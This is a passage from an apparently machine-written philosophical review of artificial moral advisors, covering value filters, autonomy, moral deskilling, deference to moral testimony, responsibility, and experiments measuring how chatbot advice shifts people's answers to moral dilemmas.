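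If the advisor declines to advise when a filter forbids an option, the user is no worse off than if they had never asked. The user may be worse off if the advisor deletes the forbidden option and ranks the others as usual. In Badea's example, Hal urgently needs insulin and could take some from Carla's house. An advisor with a filter against stealing might tell him to wait for an ambulance, even if it would come too late. If Hal trusted that advice, asking would have left him worse off. The advisor should therefore tell users whenever a filter has removed an option, and which option it was.

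Giubilini and Savulescu also expect that better software will recognise exceptions, such as killing someone who is about to blow up a building. Today's language models can probably distinguish such a killing from a terrorist attack if the user describes the situation honestly. But the filter then has to determine when killing is justified instead of simply banning it, and people disagree about that much more than about whether murder is wrong.

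### Who draws the line

Liu and colleagues object that any set of filters favours some moral principles over others, although people disagree about which are correct. They mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible starting point, but doubt that any rule is free of exceptions. A rule against all violence would be wrong when someone has to tackle an armed attacker. A rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

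They also doubt that the difficult cases are rare, since people's values conflict every day. How rare these cases are depends on what the filters cover. Most people will never have a good reason to kill anyone, so a ban on advice to kill would seldom mislead them, but the rule against discrimination could affect advice about their weekly shopping. Giubilini and Savulescu's claim that errors would be rare is therefore plausible only if the filters cover little more than the gravest acts.

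Galatolo and colleagues similarly object that choosing which values to forbid requires a view about right and wrong. This brings back the disagreement between moral systems that letting users supply their own values was supposed to avoid. Galatolo and colleagues themselves rely on moral authorities, which raises the same difficulty because somebody has to choose the authorities.

A short list of widely shared limits, such as bans on murder, torture and theft, would not be neutral either, but it does not have to be. A law against theft also takes a moral position, and few people think parliaments should wait for philosophers to agree before passing one. Because the limits are not neutral, designers have to justify them to the people who will use the advisor, which should be fairly easy for a ban on helping murderers.

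A panel of experts seems a poor way to provide that justification. Giubilini and Savulescu rely on Peter Singer's account of moral expertise, in which someone wondering whether to eat meat would learn how farms treat animals, how much animals can suffer and how diet affects health, then combine these facts with her moral views. Doing this well takes skill at working out what follows from a set of values, but that skill doesn't give her any special right to decide which values other people may hold.

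A short list of widely shared rules also does little about the echo chamber that Galatolo and colleagues fear, in which an advisor holds people to what they already believe and so can hardly improve them. A rich man who is vain, stingy and cold to strangers breaks none of these rules, so the advisor would help him act on his stinginess more efficiently. To correct him, the designers would need to add a rule such as a duty to help strangers, and many people who admire generosity would not want software to impose it.

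Adding more filters therefore makes the advisor less of an echo chamber but harder to justify. Giubilini and Savulescu, who consider relativism indefensible, suggest avoiding this tradeoff by treating the user's own code as a first step towards something more objective. Later versions could suggest other values, show what admired moral leaders did in similar situations, or even try to persuade the user.

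This could challenge the stingy man without forbidding him anything. But someone would have to choose the leaders. A user can read a filter's list of banned acts and disagree with it, but he is less likely to notice that all the examples he sees come from people with the same politics.

An advisor could instead set standards for how users reason, without restricting their values. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) proposes such standards for a Socratic assistant. Users would have to get their facts right, use concepts clearly and argue logically. They would also have to be able to imagine what other people think and feel, though not necessarily care about it.

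A value-ranking advisor could use these standards to question any value that rests on a false belief. That might work with someone who wants to keep immigrants off his street because he wrongly thinks they commit most of the crime there. It would not stop a clear-headed sadist who knows exactly how his victims feel and enjoys it. Standards of reasoning could therefore reduce the number of filters the advisor needs, but not to zero.

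### The case of John

Filters on values also miss prejudiced people whose stated values are good. Klincewicz gives the example of John, the man who does not report a police officer for verbally abusing a Chinese person. John is a white American who learned his prejudice as a child from his parents, friends and neighbours, but he gives justice and benevolence the highest possible weight. No filter would reject those values, and the advisor may well tell him to report the officer.

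Klincewicz thinks John would still do nothing. If the advisor points out that the victim is Chinese, John takes that as a reason not to report the abuse. If it points out that the officer has broken the law, he finds an excuse for the officer. Klincewicz compares him to a lynch mob in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. Police officers told the mob that lynching was illegal, but it went ahead anyway.

Changing the weights would not help, because John's fault lies in whom he applies his values to. His weights for justice and benevolence are already 1, the maximum. Even if they were lower, the effect of raising them would depend on how the advisor scores the options. Suppose it has learned from John's past answers what he means by justice. Because he does not count the victim, reporting the officer might score 0 on justice, which would contribute 0 at any weight. If John thinks a complaint would be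 unfair to the officer, the score might be -0.3. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 would then change justice's contribution from -0.15 to -0.3, making the advisor less likely to recommend reporting.

Savulescu and Maslen can answer the charge that their advisor treats all values as equally good. In a passage that Klincewicz quotes, they write that common human morality "does require some objective standards", even though people disagree on the finer points. This makes them pluralists rather than relativists. Klincewicz explains that a relativist thinks moral values depend on people's minds, so even an abhorrent value could turn out to be moral. A pluralist thinks that there are many genuine values, and perhaps several sound moral theories, but that some values are bad. Savulescu and Maslen can therefore let users choose among many values without accepting every one.

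Klincewicz accepts that this partly answers the charge of relativism, but objects that the advisor would still not improve John. That is correct if the objective standards apply only to the list of values, because John's values are all on it. But designers could also apply the standards to the scores. The advisor could have a fixed rule that everyone affected by an act counts, whatever the user thinks of them. Reporting the officer would then score well on justice, and John could not change that.

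Ben-Moshe's account of Adam Smith supports such a rule. Smith thought people learn to judge themselves by imagining how a fair and well-informed spectator would see them. Each society may have its own version of this spectator, and some of the differences are harmless. In Smith's example, manners that Russians would admire might seem rude at the French court. But in a slaveholding society, the local spectator might be fair only to slaveholders, because nobody there thinks slaves' interests count. Ben-Moshe argues that a universal spectator must consider everyone an act affects, which rules out slavery and genocide.

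Requiring users to count everyone is a modest limit, because it does not tell them how to rank their values. The requirement needs careful wording, since counting everyone cannot mean treating everyone the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people think parents should take special care of their own children, and that many regard loyalty as a virtue.

The encyclopedia describes Brad Hooker's distinction between rules that call for partiality and partiality in applying a rule. A person can impartially apply the rule that parents should look after their own children, so a mother who feeds her own children first does not apply it unfairly. People apply a rule unfairly if favouritism leads them to ignore the distinctions that matter under it. John does this, because a rule about reporting abuse by the police depends on whether there was abuse, not on the victim's ethnicity.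 He could try to rewrite the rule to cover only people like him, but the requirement to count everyone would forbid that.

With this limit, the advisor would give John the right advice, but he could still ignore it. Klincewicz wants a system that argues with its users, because an advisor tied to John's values cannot help him further once he rejects its advice.

### Advisors built on one tradition

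In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, some experts set the filters for every user, and others write versions of the advisor for particular traditions, such as Catholicism. The second role is easier to justify. A user of the Catholic advisor has chosen to be guided by Church teaching, and can check a theologian's account of it against Church documents. Users have not chosen the experts who set the general filters, and have no agreed text to check those filters against.

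The general filters still apply to every version, so they may override the tradition. A strict religious community might teach its members to shun a relative who has left the faith. If the filters require tolerance, even an advisor written by that community's own experts could not recommend this. Some members would be relieved, but others would say the advisor no longer represented their religion. Liberal principles are a natural choice for filters in a liberal society, but they restrict some traditions more than others.

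A tradition can also make the echo chamber bigger. It may correct a user's personal prejudices. For example, a Catholic advisor could tell a Catholic like John that his Church does not allow him to disregard Chinese people. But the advisor would be much less likely to reveal the tradition's own mistakes.

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose chatbot to answer as a Catholic or a utilitarian would. This is much easier than building a separate advisor, but the user may not know whether any expert has checked the principles behind the answer.

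Some proposals would promote a school of thought through influence and not just advice. Lara describes Klincewicz's plan for robots that nudge people towards the habits of the ancient Stoics, such as not worrying about things they cannot control. Borenstein and Arkin suggested, as an illustration, companion robots that use incentives to encourage attitudes that fit John Rawls's principles of justice. Lara does not object to the Stoic robots, because they would help people think calmly. The Rawlsian robots seem worse to Lara because they would use people's psychological habits to lead them to a particular moral position without much thought. By that standard the Catholic advisor does fairly well, since its user knows which doctrine she has chosen and can see what it recommends.

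*AI Moral Enhancement* proposes a system with several AI conversation partners, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. A user could discuss a problem with a Stoic and then with a Buddhist, which would make an echo chamber less likely. The designers would not have to decide which tradition is right, but they would still have to decide which ones to include. A user deciding whether to report her friend might also come away with two well-argued answers and no way to choose between them.

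## Whether following the advice improves the person

Suppose a user with decent values enters how much each one matters to her, the software scores her options sensibly, and she follows its recommendation. She will probably act better than she would have alone. Philosophers disagree about whether she also becomes a better person, and some think she could become a worse one.

### Autonomy

Savulescu and Maslen argue that an advisor fitted to its user makes her more autonomous, because it helps her overcome her natural psychological limitations. Once the advisor tells the supermarket shopper which eggs are really free-range, her shopping reflects what she cares about. Giubilini and Savulescu similarly claim that the advisor lets people act on their own moral outlook as well as possible, within the filters' limits.

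Lara distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. The first is having alternatives to choose from, including bad ones, which Harris wanted to protect as the "freedom to fall". The advisor leaves these alternatives open, since the user can ignore it. Lara does not think they matter much anyway, and mentions Savulescu and Persson's thought experiment about the God Machine, a computer that stops people only when they are about to cause great harm or injustice. Savulescu and Persson argue that these people would still act freely, although with fewer real choices.

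Lara cares more about self-determination. It requires people to identify, after reflection, with their values and the judgements they draw from them, and to have the confidence and self-control to act on them. An advisor could help with self-control, for example by suggesting that users put off a difficult conversation until they have eaten. But users can enter their weights without much thought, and after that they only accept or reject what the software has worked out. Lara concedes that this approach respects autonomy better than a machine that gives orders, but doubts that it increases autonomy by much.

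That standard seems too strict for small decisions, since few people would say that a shopper gives up her autonomy by trusting a free-range label. It is more convincing for large decisions. A woman who reports her friend because reporting scored higher, but can't say why it did, has decided very little for herself. The autonomy argument is therefore strongest when the user lacks facts and weaker when she must make a difficult judgement.

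Setting up the advisor might make people think about their values. Giubilini and Savulescu expect its questions to help the user clarify her goals to herself as well as to the software. They add that it could help her develop morally by suggesting considerations she had overlooked, such as fair trade. This is plausible because many people have never asked themselves whether fairness matters more to them than loyalty. Landes and colleagues suspect the effect will not last, because a user may feel her moral work is done once she has configured the advisor. Both could be right about the same person, who might think hard about her values during setup but rarely in the following year.

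### When the advice is surprising

One objection to the advisor is that people will ignore advice that seems wrong to them. Giubilini and Savulescu see such advice as an advantage, because it can push the user towards reflective equilibrium. Their example is a utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give away half her income.

Besides settling for a third or giving up utilitarianism, she could accept that giving away a large share is a duty, though she used to think it went beyond duty. She could switch to "easy rescue" utilitarianism, which requires people to do the most good only when the sacrifice is not too great. Or she could add principles from another outlook, such as a religious one. The advisor would store her revised criteria, so its later advice should be closer to what she believes on reflection.

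Giubilini and Savulescu think people need this outside prompting because most cannot weigh competing fundamental principles on their own. They cite research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggesting that liberals and conservatives base their moral views on different sets of intuitions, and that reasoning has little effect on these intuitions.

The difficulty is that a user can adjust her principles for bad reasons as well as good ones. Suppose the utilitarian gives net utility a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The software scores giving half her income at 0.9, a third at 0.7 and a tenth at 0.3, so it recommends half. She is shocked, and adds relationships to her list, because money she gives away cannot go to her children. On that value the three options score -0.8, -0.3 and 0.1. If relationships have a weight of w, the totals are:

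- half: 0.9 - 0.8w
- a third: 0.7 - 0.3w
- a tenth: 0.3 + 0.1w

Giving a third scores higher than giving half when w is above 0.4. Giving a tenth never scores higher than giving a third, because the two tie only when w is at its maximum of 1. The advisor therefore recommends giving a third, the comfortable answer, for any w between 0.4 and 1.

Perhaps she had left out something she cares about, and the shock reminded her of it. Or perhaps she looked for a change that would let her keep more of her money. The new weight and the fit between her principles and her judgements would be the same in both cases.

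A person thinking alone can easily cite her family as a reason not to give to charity, then forget them when she decides whether to play golf. Software could make that excuse harder to sustain by applying her new weight for relationships to every decision. If she sets it at 0.5, the advisor might start telling her to spend her Saturdays with her mother instead of at the golf club. If she rejects that advice too, she probably did not value relationships as much as she said.

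### Advice the user does not understand

Lara and Deckers object that advisors working from the user's own values leave her too passive. She does not need to understand how her values lead to the recommendation, so her moral skills may hardly improve. If the machine stopped working, her decisions might be little better than they were before she bought it.

O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Flora, who is deciding whether to eat the grilled chicken her grandmother has lovingly cooked for her. Suppose that eating it is the best choice given Flora's values. If she eats it only because the software recommended it, she may never notice that she ought to appreciate her grandmother's effort, or that accepting the dish would show respect. The next time a relative cooks for her, she will be no better at deciding what to do.

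A weighted sum is easier to explain than most of what AI systems do, because the user can see how much each value added to or took from an option's total. But this doesn't explain the scores that go into the sum, which involve most of the moral judgement. O'Neill and colleagues doubted that a system could explain those scores, because the computations behind them would be too complex to translate into moral concepts.

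Today's language models can generate plain-language reasons for a score, although these may not be the reasons that produced it. The user can still learn from them. If she reads that an action would make a friend lose his job, and this is true, she has a good reason to hesitate even if that fact did not affect the score. But she has to read the explanation, and the design doesn't require her to.

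Lara and Deckers also object that the system recommends whatever accords with the user's values without encouraging her to question them. She can change her weights at any time, but they doubt that she will, because people are reluctant to change their moral values and would be even more reluctant if they thought a reliable machine supported their decisions. Landes and colleagues add that people generally think their own moral values are better than other people's. According to Lara and Deckers, Savulescu and Maslen recognised in 2015 that using their system might encourage deference rather than "deeper reflection".

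This objection is right about users whom the advice never surprises, such as a stingy man who is comfortable with his stinginess, but not about the utilitarian, who has a reason to question her values.

### Whether moral skill fades like a sense of direction

Lara and Deckers worry that users will fail to improve, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor's deskilling argument suggests that they could get worse. According to Landes and colleagues, Vallor holds that people acquire moral skill through repeated practice in the right conditions. Moral rules don't remove the need for practice, because even a utilitarian has to notice which features of a situation matter before applying the theory. If a machine does the noticing and weighing, people practise less and the skill fades.

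Landes and colleagues compare relying on a moral advisor with relying on satellite navigation. They cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory when people had to navigate without it. Someone who loses the ability to read a map may not mind, because map reading is useful only for getting somewhere and a phone does that well. Vallor, however, regards moral skills as valuable in themselves because they help to form a virtuous character. On this view, becoming a better cook would not make up for becoming worse at moral judgment.

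If Lara and Deckers are right, a user who loses her advisor will decide about as well as she did before she had it, but if the deskilling argument is right, she will decide worse than she did before. Landes and colleagues predict the first outcome in one passage and warn of the second in another, but evidence for one would not support the other.

The comparison with navigation is also weaker than it looks, because asking the advisor doesn't always replace practice. A driver who follows a satellite navigation system would otherwise have had to find the route, so every assisted journey replaces some practice. The owner of the empty cup would otherwise have dropped it in the nearest bin without thinking, so she loses no practice by asking the advisor. Users who would have deliberated carefully have the most to lose, such as one who would have lain awake over her friend's expense claims.

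People also use moral skills throughout the day without consulting an advisor, for example when they decide how to speak to a tired child or whether a joke will hurt someone. A user who consults the advisor once a week still gets plenty of practice. Savulescu and Maslen's prompter would change this because its alerts would take over noticing, the part of moral skill that Vallor's argument stresses, and more helpful alerts would take over more of it.

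Moral deskilling would be worse than losing a sense of direction in one respect, because bad moral advice often gives no obvious sign that it is wrong. A driver who ends up at a river knows that something has gone wrong, but a user whose own moral judgement had weakened would be less able to spot bad advice.

Machines can also improve a human skill. Landes and colleagues mention research on professional Go players, who played better after observing how AI programs play, because they learned new strategies. The players could then use those strategies in their own games and see whether they won. A user could study an advisor's reasoning in the same way, but her own decisions would seldom have such a clear result.

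Deskilling seems to be a real risk for people who take most of their hard decisions to an advisor and read only its conclusion, but a small one for people who use it to check facts.

### Being told and being shown

Landes and colleagues think the important question is how the user learns from the advisor. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point out of the window so that she sees it herself. If he tells her and she later finds out that he is unreliable, she loses her reason to believe it, whereas his reliability does not matter if he points. Landes and colleagues call the first way of learning deference to an authority and the second inspiration.

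A speaker can inspire someone to see a truth that the speaker doesn't know. In one example, Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij in which one tells the other, "you really messed up the stats". One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. Similarly, an AI system that isn't a moral expert, or that has no beliefs at all, could prompt a user to see something true.

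They want designers to build "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines", and class value-ranking advisors as authority machines. Users would trust the advice more because it came from their own values, and would have little reason to think about it further.

However, Landes and colleagues also say that how the user treats the output matters, as well as its form. A question can work as an instruction, as when a waiter asks whether a customer is sure about the steak. An assertion can also prompt reflection. For example, a user who reads that eating steak is right because it will bring her the most pleasure may recognise this as her real reason and find it a poor one.

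Whether an advisor acts as an authority or an inspiration can depend on how much it explains and how much the user reads. An advisor that says only "talk to him first" tells the user what to do. If it also says that the friend would probably lose his job, and that she gave a high weight to not harming people, it shows her reasons she can consider for herself. The same response could still be an authority for a user in a hurry who reads only the recommendation, and an inspiration for one who also reads the reasons.

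The user also has to take the software seriously. Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she goes back and checks when Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks the same question. An advisor needs enough credibility that people consider what it says, but not so much that they obey without thinking. That balance is hard to design for, because a record of good advice makes people more likely to do both.

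### Whether improvement has to change motives

This preference for inspiration rests on Landes and colleagues' view that an intervention morally enhances someone only if it improves her motivation, so that she becomes more disposed to do what she ought for its own sake. They call this a minimal view because, under nearly every moral theory, people must sometimes put others' interests before their own.

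But their case for inspiration is mostly about understanding, and people can understand what they ought to do without wanting to do it. Their own weak-willed donor already knows that he should give his spare money away, so telling him again will not help. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a more extreme case, in which people with brain damage still knew how they should behave but did not do so, because emotions such as guilt and sympathy no longer worked properly.

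Lara and Deckers, whose Socratic assistant Landes and colleagues favour, admit that AI can at first correct only cognitive limitations, but they hope that good arguments will gradually change what people feel. Giubilini and Savulescu go beyond advice and suggest stories and games that encourage empathy, as well as neurofeedback, in which people watch readings of their own brain activity and learn to alter it. They cite a study in which people changed activity in brain networks related to empathy, but say that research on the method is at an early stage.

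The premise also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a woman already badly wants to do right and lacks only information. Her advisor supplies it, and she follows its recommendations even when doing so takes money and time. Landes and colleagues would have to say that the advisor has not enhanced her, although it has given her exactly the help she wanted and other people are better off.

### What moral deference lacks

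Many philosophers think there is something wrong with taking moral views on trust. In *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, Andow (2020) confirmed in a study that ordinary people think differently about testimony on moral and descriptive matters. For example, it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a stranger says so, though it seems fine to believe a stranger about the time of the next train.

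The philosopher Sarah McGrath calls moral deference "pure" when the person already has the relevant non-moral facts and takes only the moral verdict on trust. Such deference seems odd, which puzzles McGrath because if there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a doctor.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) discusses several explanations of what might be wrong with trusting moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. It may also be that people should try to gain and use moral understanding instead, or that trusting others damages their character. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities: giving moral explanations, following them and drawing moral conclusions. A person who knows only on someone's word that she should not steal from a friend may be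 unable to work out a slightly different case, such as whether she may keep money the friend has forgotten lending her. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills also suggests that grasping the reasons allows people to meet Kant's standard of acting because of duty and not merely in accordance with it.

Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions, much like an artificial moral advisor. Landes and colleagues report his argument that someone who relies on another's word can do what a virtuous person would do but will not develop virtue that way. Someone who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend says it is right does not appreciate what is wrong with eating animals, and there is something insincere about her veganism.

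Other philosophers defend deferring to moral advice. Paulina Sliwa argues that people often do well to ask for it, for instance when they are too involved in a situation to judge it fairly. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa rejects Hills's distinction between understanding and knowledge, and holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. If so, knowing when to ask for help might be part of moral understanding. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal rather than bad. Someone who disregards reliable advice gains no understanding by doing so.

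David Enoch goes further and argues that refusing to defer can be wrong. If a person has access to a more reliable moral judge and follows her own view anyway, she increases the risk of wronging someone else. In the expense case, the friend could lose his job because she wanted to exercise her own judgement, which seems a poor reason to put him at risk.

Enoch's argument is a powerful one for deferring to somebody who is better at telling right from wrong. It applies less clearly to a value-ranking advisor, which is built to work out reliably what follows from the user's weights. If her weights are badly wrong, the advisor may do this perfectly and still make her more likely to treat other people wrongly. The argument therefore supports following the advisor only if the user's values are already fairly good and the software applies them better than she does.

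Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, claims that the main objections to moral deference all fail, including those based on understanding, virtue and autonomy, but still defends a moderate pessimism about it. As Landes and colleagues explain the alternative, members of a community work out their morality together, and each has a duty to contribute her own judgement. Those who merely defer free-ride on other people's thinking and are less likely to notice when a priest, parent or philosopher is mistaken.

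That concern is greater for software than for priests, because one model could advise millions of people. Its advice would vary somewhat because users rank their values differently. But if the model misjudged what loyalty requires, it would make the same mistake for all of them, and fewer people would still be used to thinking about loyalty for themselves.

### Whose judgement the user follows

A defender of value-ranking advisors can reply that none of this applies to them, because the user is following her own values. She relies on her own judgment for the principles and trusts the advisor only about what they require.

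How much moral judgement she takes on trust depends on what lies behind that claim.

| Part of the advice | Who supplies it | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The user | Nothing |
| Facts, such as whether the friend would lose his job | Software | A factual claim |
| Scores, such as how far reporting him compromises the friendship | Software | Partly a moral judgement |
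| The rule for combining scores | Designers | A moral judgement she may not notice |

Which bin to use for the empty cup is almost entirely a factual question. Once the user knows which one leads to a recycling plant, they have nothing left to judge, so following the advice is not moral deference. In the expense case, the advice depended on the software's score for relationships, so a user who follows it is deferring to the software about what friendship requires.

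She may not realise this, because she sees her own weights on the screen and may think the whole recommendation is hers. In one way she is worse off than someone who asks a priest, because that person knows whose opinion he is getting and can allow for it. O'Neill and colleagues argue that no advisor can be fully personalised, because its designers, the company that built it and many others influence the advice in ways that no user could reconstruct.

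Still, people often ask each other for this kind of help. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that deferring to another person may be acceptable when little is at stake, when the advice is about how to put shared values into practice, or when someone cannot settle a difficult question and reasonably expects others to do better. A value-ranking advisor seems to fit the second case. A friend who knows how much a user values loyalty might give her much the same advice, and few people would object if she took it. But O'Neill and colleagues caution that human advisers can be held responsible for what they say, and that this safeguard may be missing when people defer to software.

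The simplest way to reduce the deference is to let the user set or approve the scores that decide the result. The advisor could tell her that the choice depends on how far reporting would betray the friendship, and ask what she thinks. She would then rely on it for facts and arithmetic but make the central moral judgement herself. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential. Discussing a disputed score would come closer to that than a recommendation alone. It would also take longer, and some users will have bought the advisor to avoid this work.

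### Who answers for the act

If the advice turns out badly, the user cannot pass the responsibility to the software. On an account that goes back to Aristotle, a person is responsible for an act if she starts it herself, nobody forces her, she knows the relevant circumstances and she has deliberated. A user who reports her friend on the advisor's recommendation chose to consult it and could have ignored it. The advisor answered her question, for her purposes, using values and facts that people supplied. If she followed it without deliberating, her own omission does not excuse her.

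If the advisor wrongly told her that the friend had already received two warnings, that might excuse her, because she didn't know something important when she acted. Some of the blame might then shift to the company that made the advisor, especially if it knew about such errors.

*Are we heading towards a post responsibility era?* (Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, 2022) describes another idea of responsibility, as answerability. People are answerable when others can rightly ask them to explain their conduct, and how much others blame them depends on how good their explanation is. The friend could fairly ask the user why she reported him. He might accept that a junior colleague was about to take the blame, but he would not be satisfied to hear that reporting had the higher total. A user who follows the advice without learning the reasons for it is still answerable for what she did but cannot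 explain it.

### Which kind of improvement each argument concerns

Many of these arguments do not conflict, because they are about different kinds of improvement. The table sorts them by whether the improvement is behavioural, cognitive or motivational.

| Kind of improvement | Arguments for the advisor | Arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | It helps people act on their own values; deferring to a better judge reduces the risk of wronging others | Better compliance with bad values is not an improvement |
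| Cognitive | Choosing weights and getting surprising advice make people think | Users need not understand the advice or question their values; their skills may fade |
| Motivational | Better arguments may gradually change what people feel | Being told what to do does not make people care more; acting on another's word does not build virtue |

Fileva's argument is about what people owe their community and would apply even if the advisor had improved the user in all three ways, so it does not fit any row.

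The behavioural case is the most secure, provided the user's values are decent and the scores are sound. The cognitive arguments point in both directions, and which are stronger probably depends on details that experiments can test, such as whether the advisor shows its reasons and whether the user reads them. The motivational case is the weakest, because the software takes as given how much the user says she cares about each value.

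## What experiments show about moral advice from AI

In the experiments described here, researchers gave people moral advice or arguments from a chatbot and checked whether their answers to dilemmas changed. The results show how readily people accept moral advice from software. However, none of the chatbots worked from value weights that participants had entered, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about value-ranking advisors and cannot show whether using one changes how people later judge or act.

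A changed answer can have several causes. Suppose a user plans to keep quiet about her friend's expense claims, reads the software's advice to "talk to him first" and changes her answer. She may have accepted the advice out of deference to the software. She may have reflected and seen a reason she had missed, such as the risk that a junior colleague would take the blame. Or she may not have changed her mind, and be giving the answer she believes the researchers want. A rating scale would record the same change in all three cases.

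### Advice with and without reasons

One way to test whether people defer to advice or reflect on it is to give them the advice without reasons. If people change their minds because an argument convinces them, advice without reasons should have less effect.

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl presented the footbridge dilemma to 1,269 people from an online panel (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). In this dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Before answering, each person read advice for or against pushing him, and some also read an argument for that advice. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". The table gives the share of people who then thought it right to push the stranger.

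| Source of the advice | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Including an argument made a difference of at most 7 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much each recommendation changed people's answers. Most people in other studies reject pushing the stranger, so the advice to push probably had the larger effect.

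Krügel and colleagues think that people find dilemmas burdensome and accept almost any advice to escape them. That would be deference, but the footbridge case is a poor test of it because the arguments are so obvious. Someone who reads only "push him" can work out for herself that five lives outweigh one, in which case she is responding to a reason even though nobody gave her one.

Krügel and colleagues also suggest that people follow the advice first and justify it afterwards. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible, although the wording was the same and they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people who followed a source with little authority may have been the ones who found its advice especially plausible. Random assignment does not rule this out, since people chose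 whether to follow the advice.

For *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments in Britain with everyday dilemmas. (Landes and other colleagues had earlier argued for "inspiration machines".) In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants answered on a slider from -50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one.

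In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers credited the advice to either ChatGPT or a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source had no detectable effect on their answers, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

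The second experiment tested whether a record of bad advice would make a chatbot less persuasive. Each of 490 people answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. For some participants, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who were not doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a quality scale from -50 to 50, people rated this version -33 and the helpful version 38. AdviceAI then gave what appeared to be sensible advice on the original dilemma. Selfish advice moved people's answers by about 18 points, whichever version they had used.

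This result fits either explanation, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who gives it. The third experiment, with 663 people, therefore varied the reasons. Everyone received selfish advice from a helpful AdviceAI. Some read good reasons for it, and some read the recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. Others read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

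People moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when they got no reasons. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, but the difference could be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. People who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers had moved hardly any further than those of people who got no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if they see nothing obviously wrong.

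This is the best evidence of deference in any of these studies, but it is not conclusive. The neutral summary mentioned the main reason for breaking the promise, which is that the laptop could sell for $300 online. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the 7-point shift may have come from thinking again. A shift of 7 or 10 points on a 100-point scale is also small, and Landes and colleagues say the persuasion was far from overriding.

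If people do check advice this way, showing them how the advisor reached its total may help less than its designers hope. A user could take a neat table of scores as a sign of quality without reading it. The check would catch an absurd claim, such as that laptops are sentient, but it would probably miss a score of -0.2 for reporting a friend when the user herself would have given -0.9.

### Chatbots that argue for a moral outlook

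In those experiments, people read a few sentences of advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral duties or from utilitarian principles.

In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a greater good, so duty and utility conflict. In the other half, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both tell people to reject it. By comparing the two halves, researchers can calculate separate utilitarian and duty scores:

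U = C - I

D = I / (1 - U)

I is the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harmful act, and C is the same share for dilemmas without a conflict. Suppose a woman rejects the harm in 6 of the 10 conflicting dilemmas and 9 of the 10 others. Her utilitarian score, U, is 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3, and her duty score, D, is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If she later rejects the harm in only 4 of the conflicting dilemmas, U rises to 0.5 and D falls to 0.8. She has become much more willing to do harm for a greater good, but is nearly as averse to harm as before.

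In the first of two studies, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their assigned model and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone. After the discussions, people who had talked to the duty-based model scored higher on duty than the other group (d = 0.90), and those who had talked to the utilitarian model scored higher on utilitarianism (d = 0.98). Two weeks later the differences were smaller but still substantial (d = 0.53 and 0.73).

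The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, the duty-based model raised duty scores (d = 0.77) and lowered utilitarian scores by almost as much. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67) and left duty scores about the same.

Lyu and colleagues infer from the first study that people had internalised the arguments. That may be true, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time. Someone who remembered deciding it was wrong to push the stranger could give the same answer two weeks later without having adopted any principle. By contrast, in the 2026 value-priority experiment, where the chatbots promoted no values, the shift had mostly faded by the next task, which used a new dilemma and different questions.

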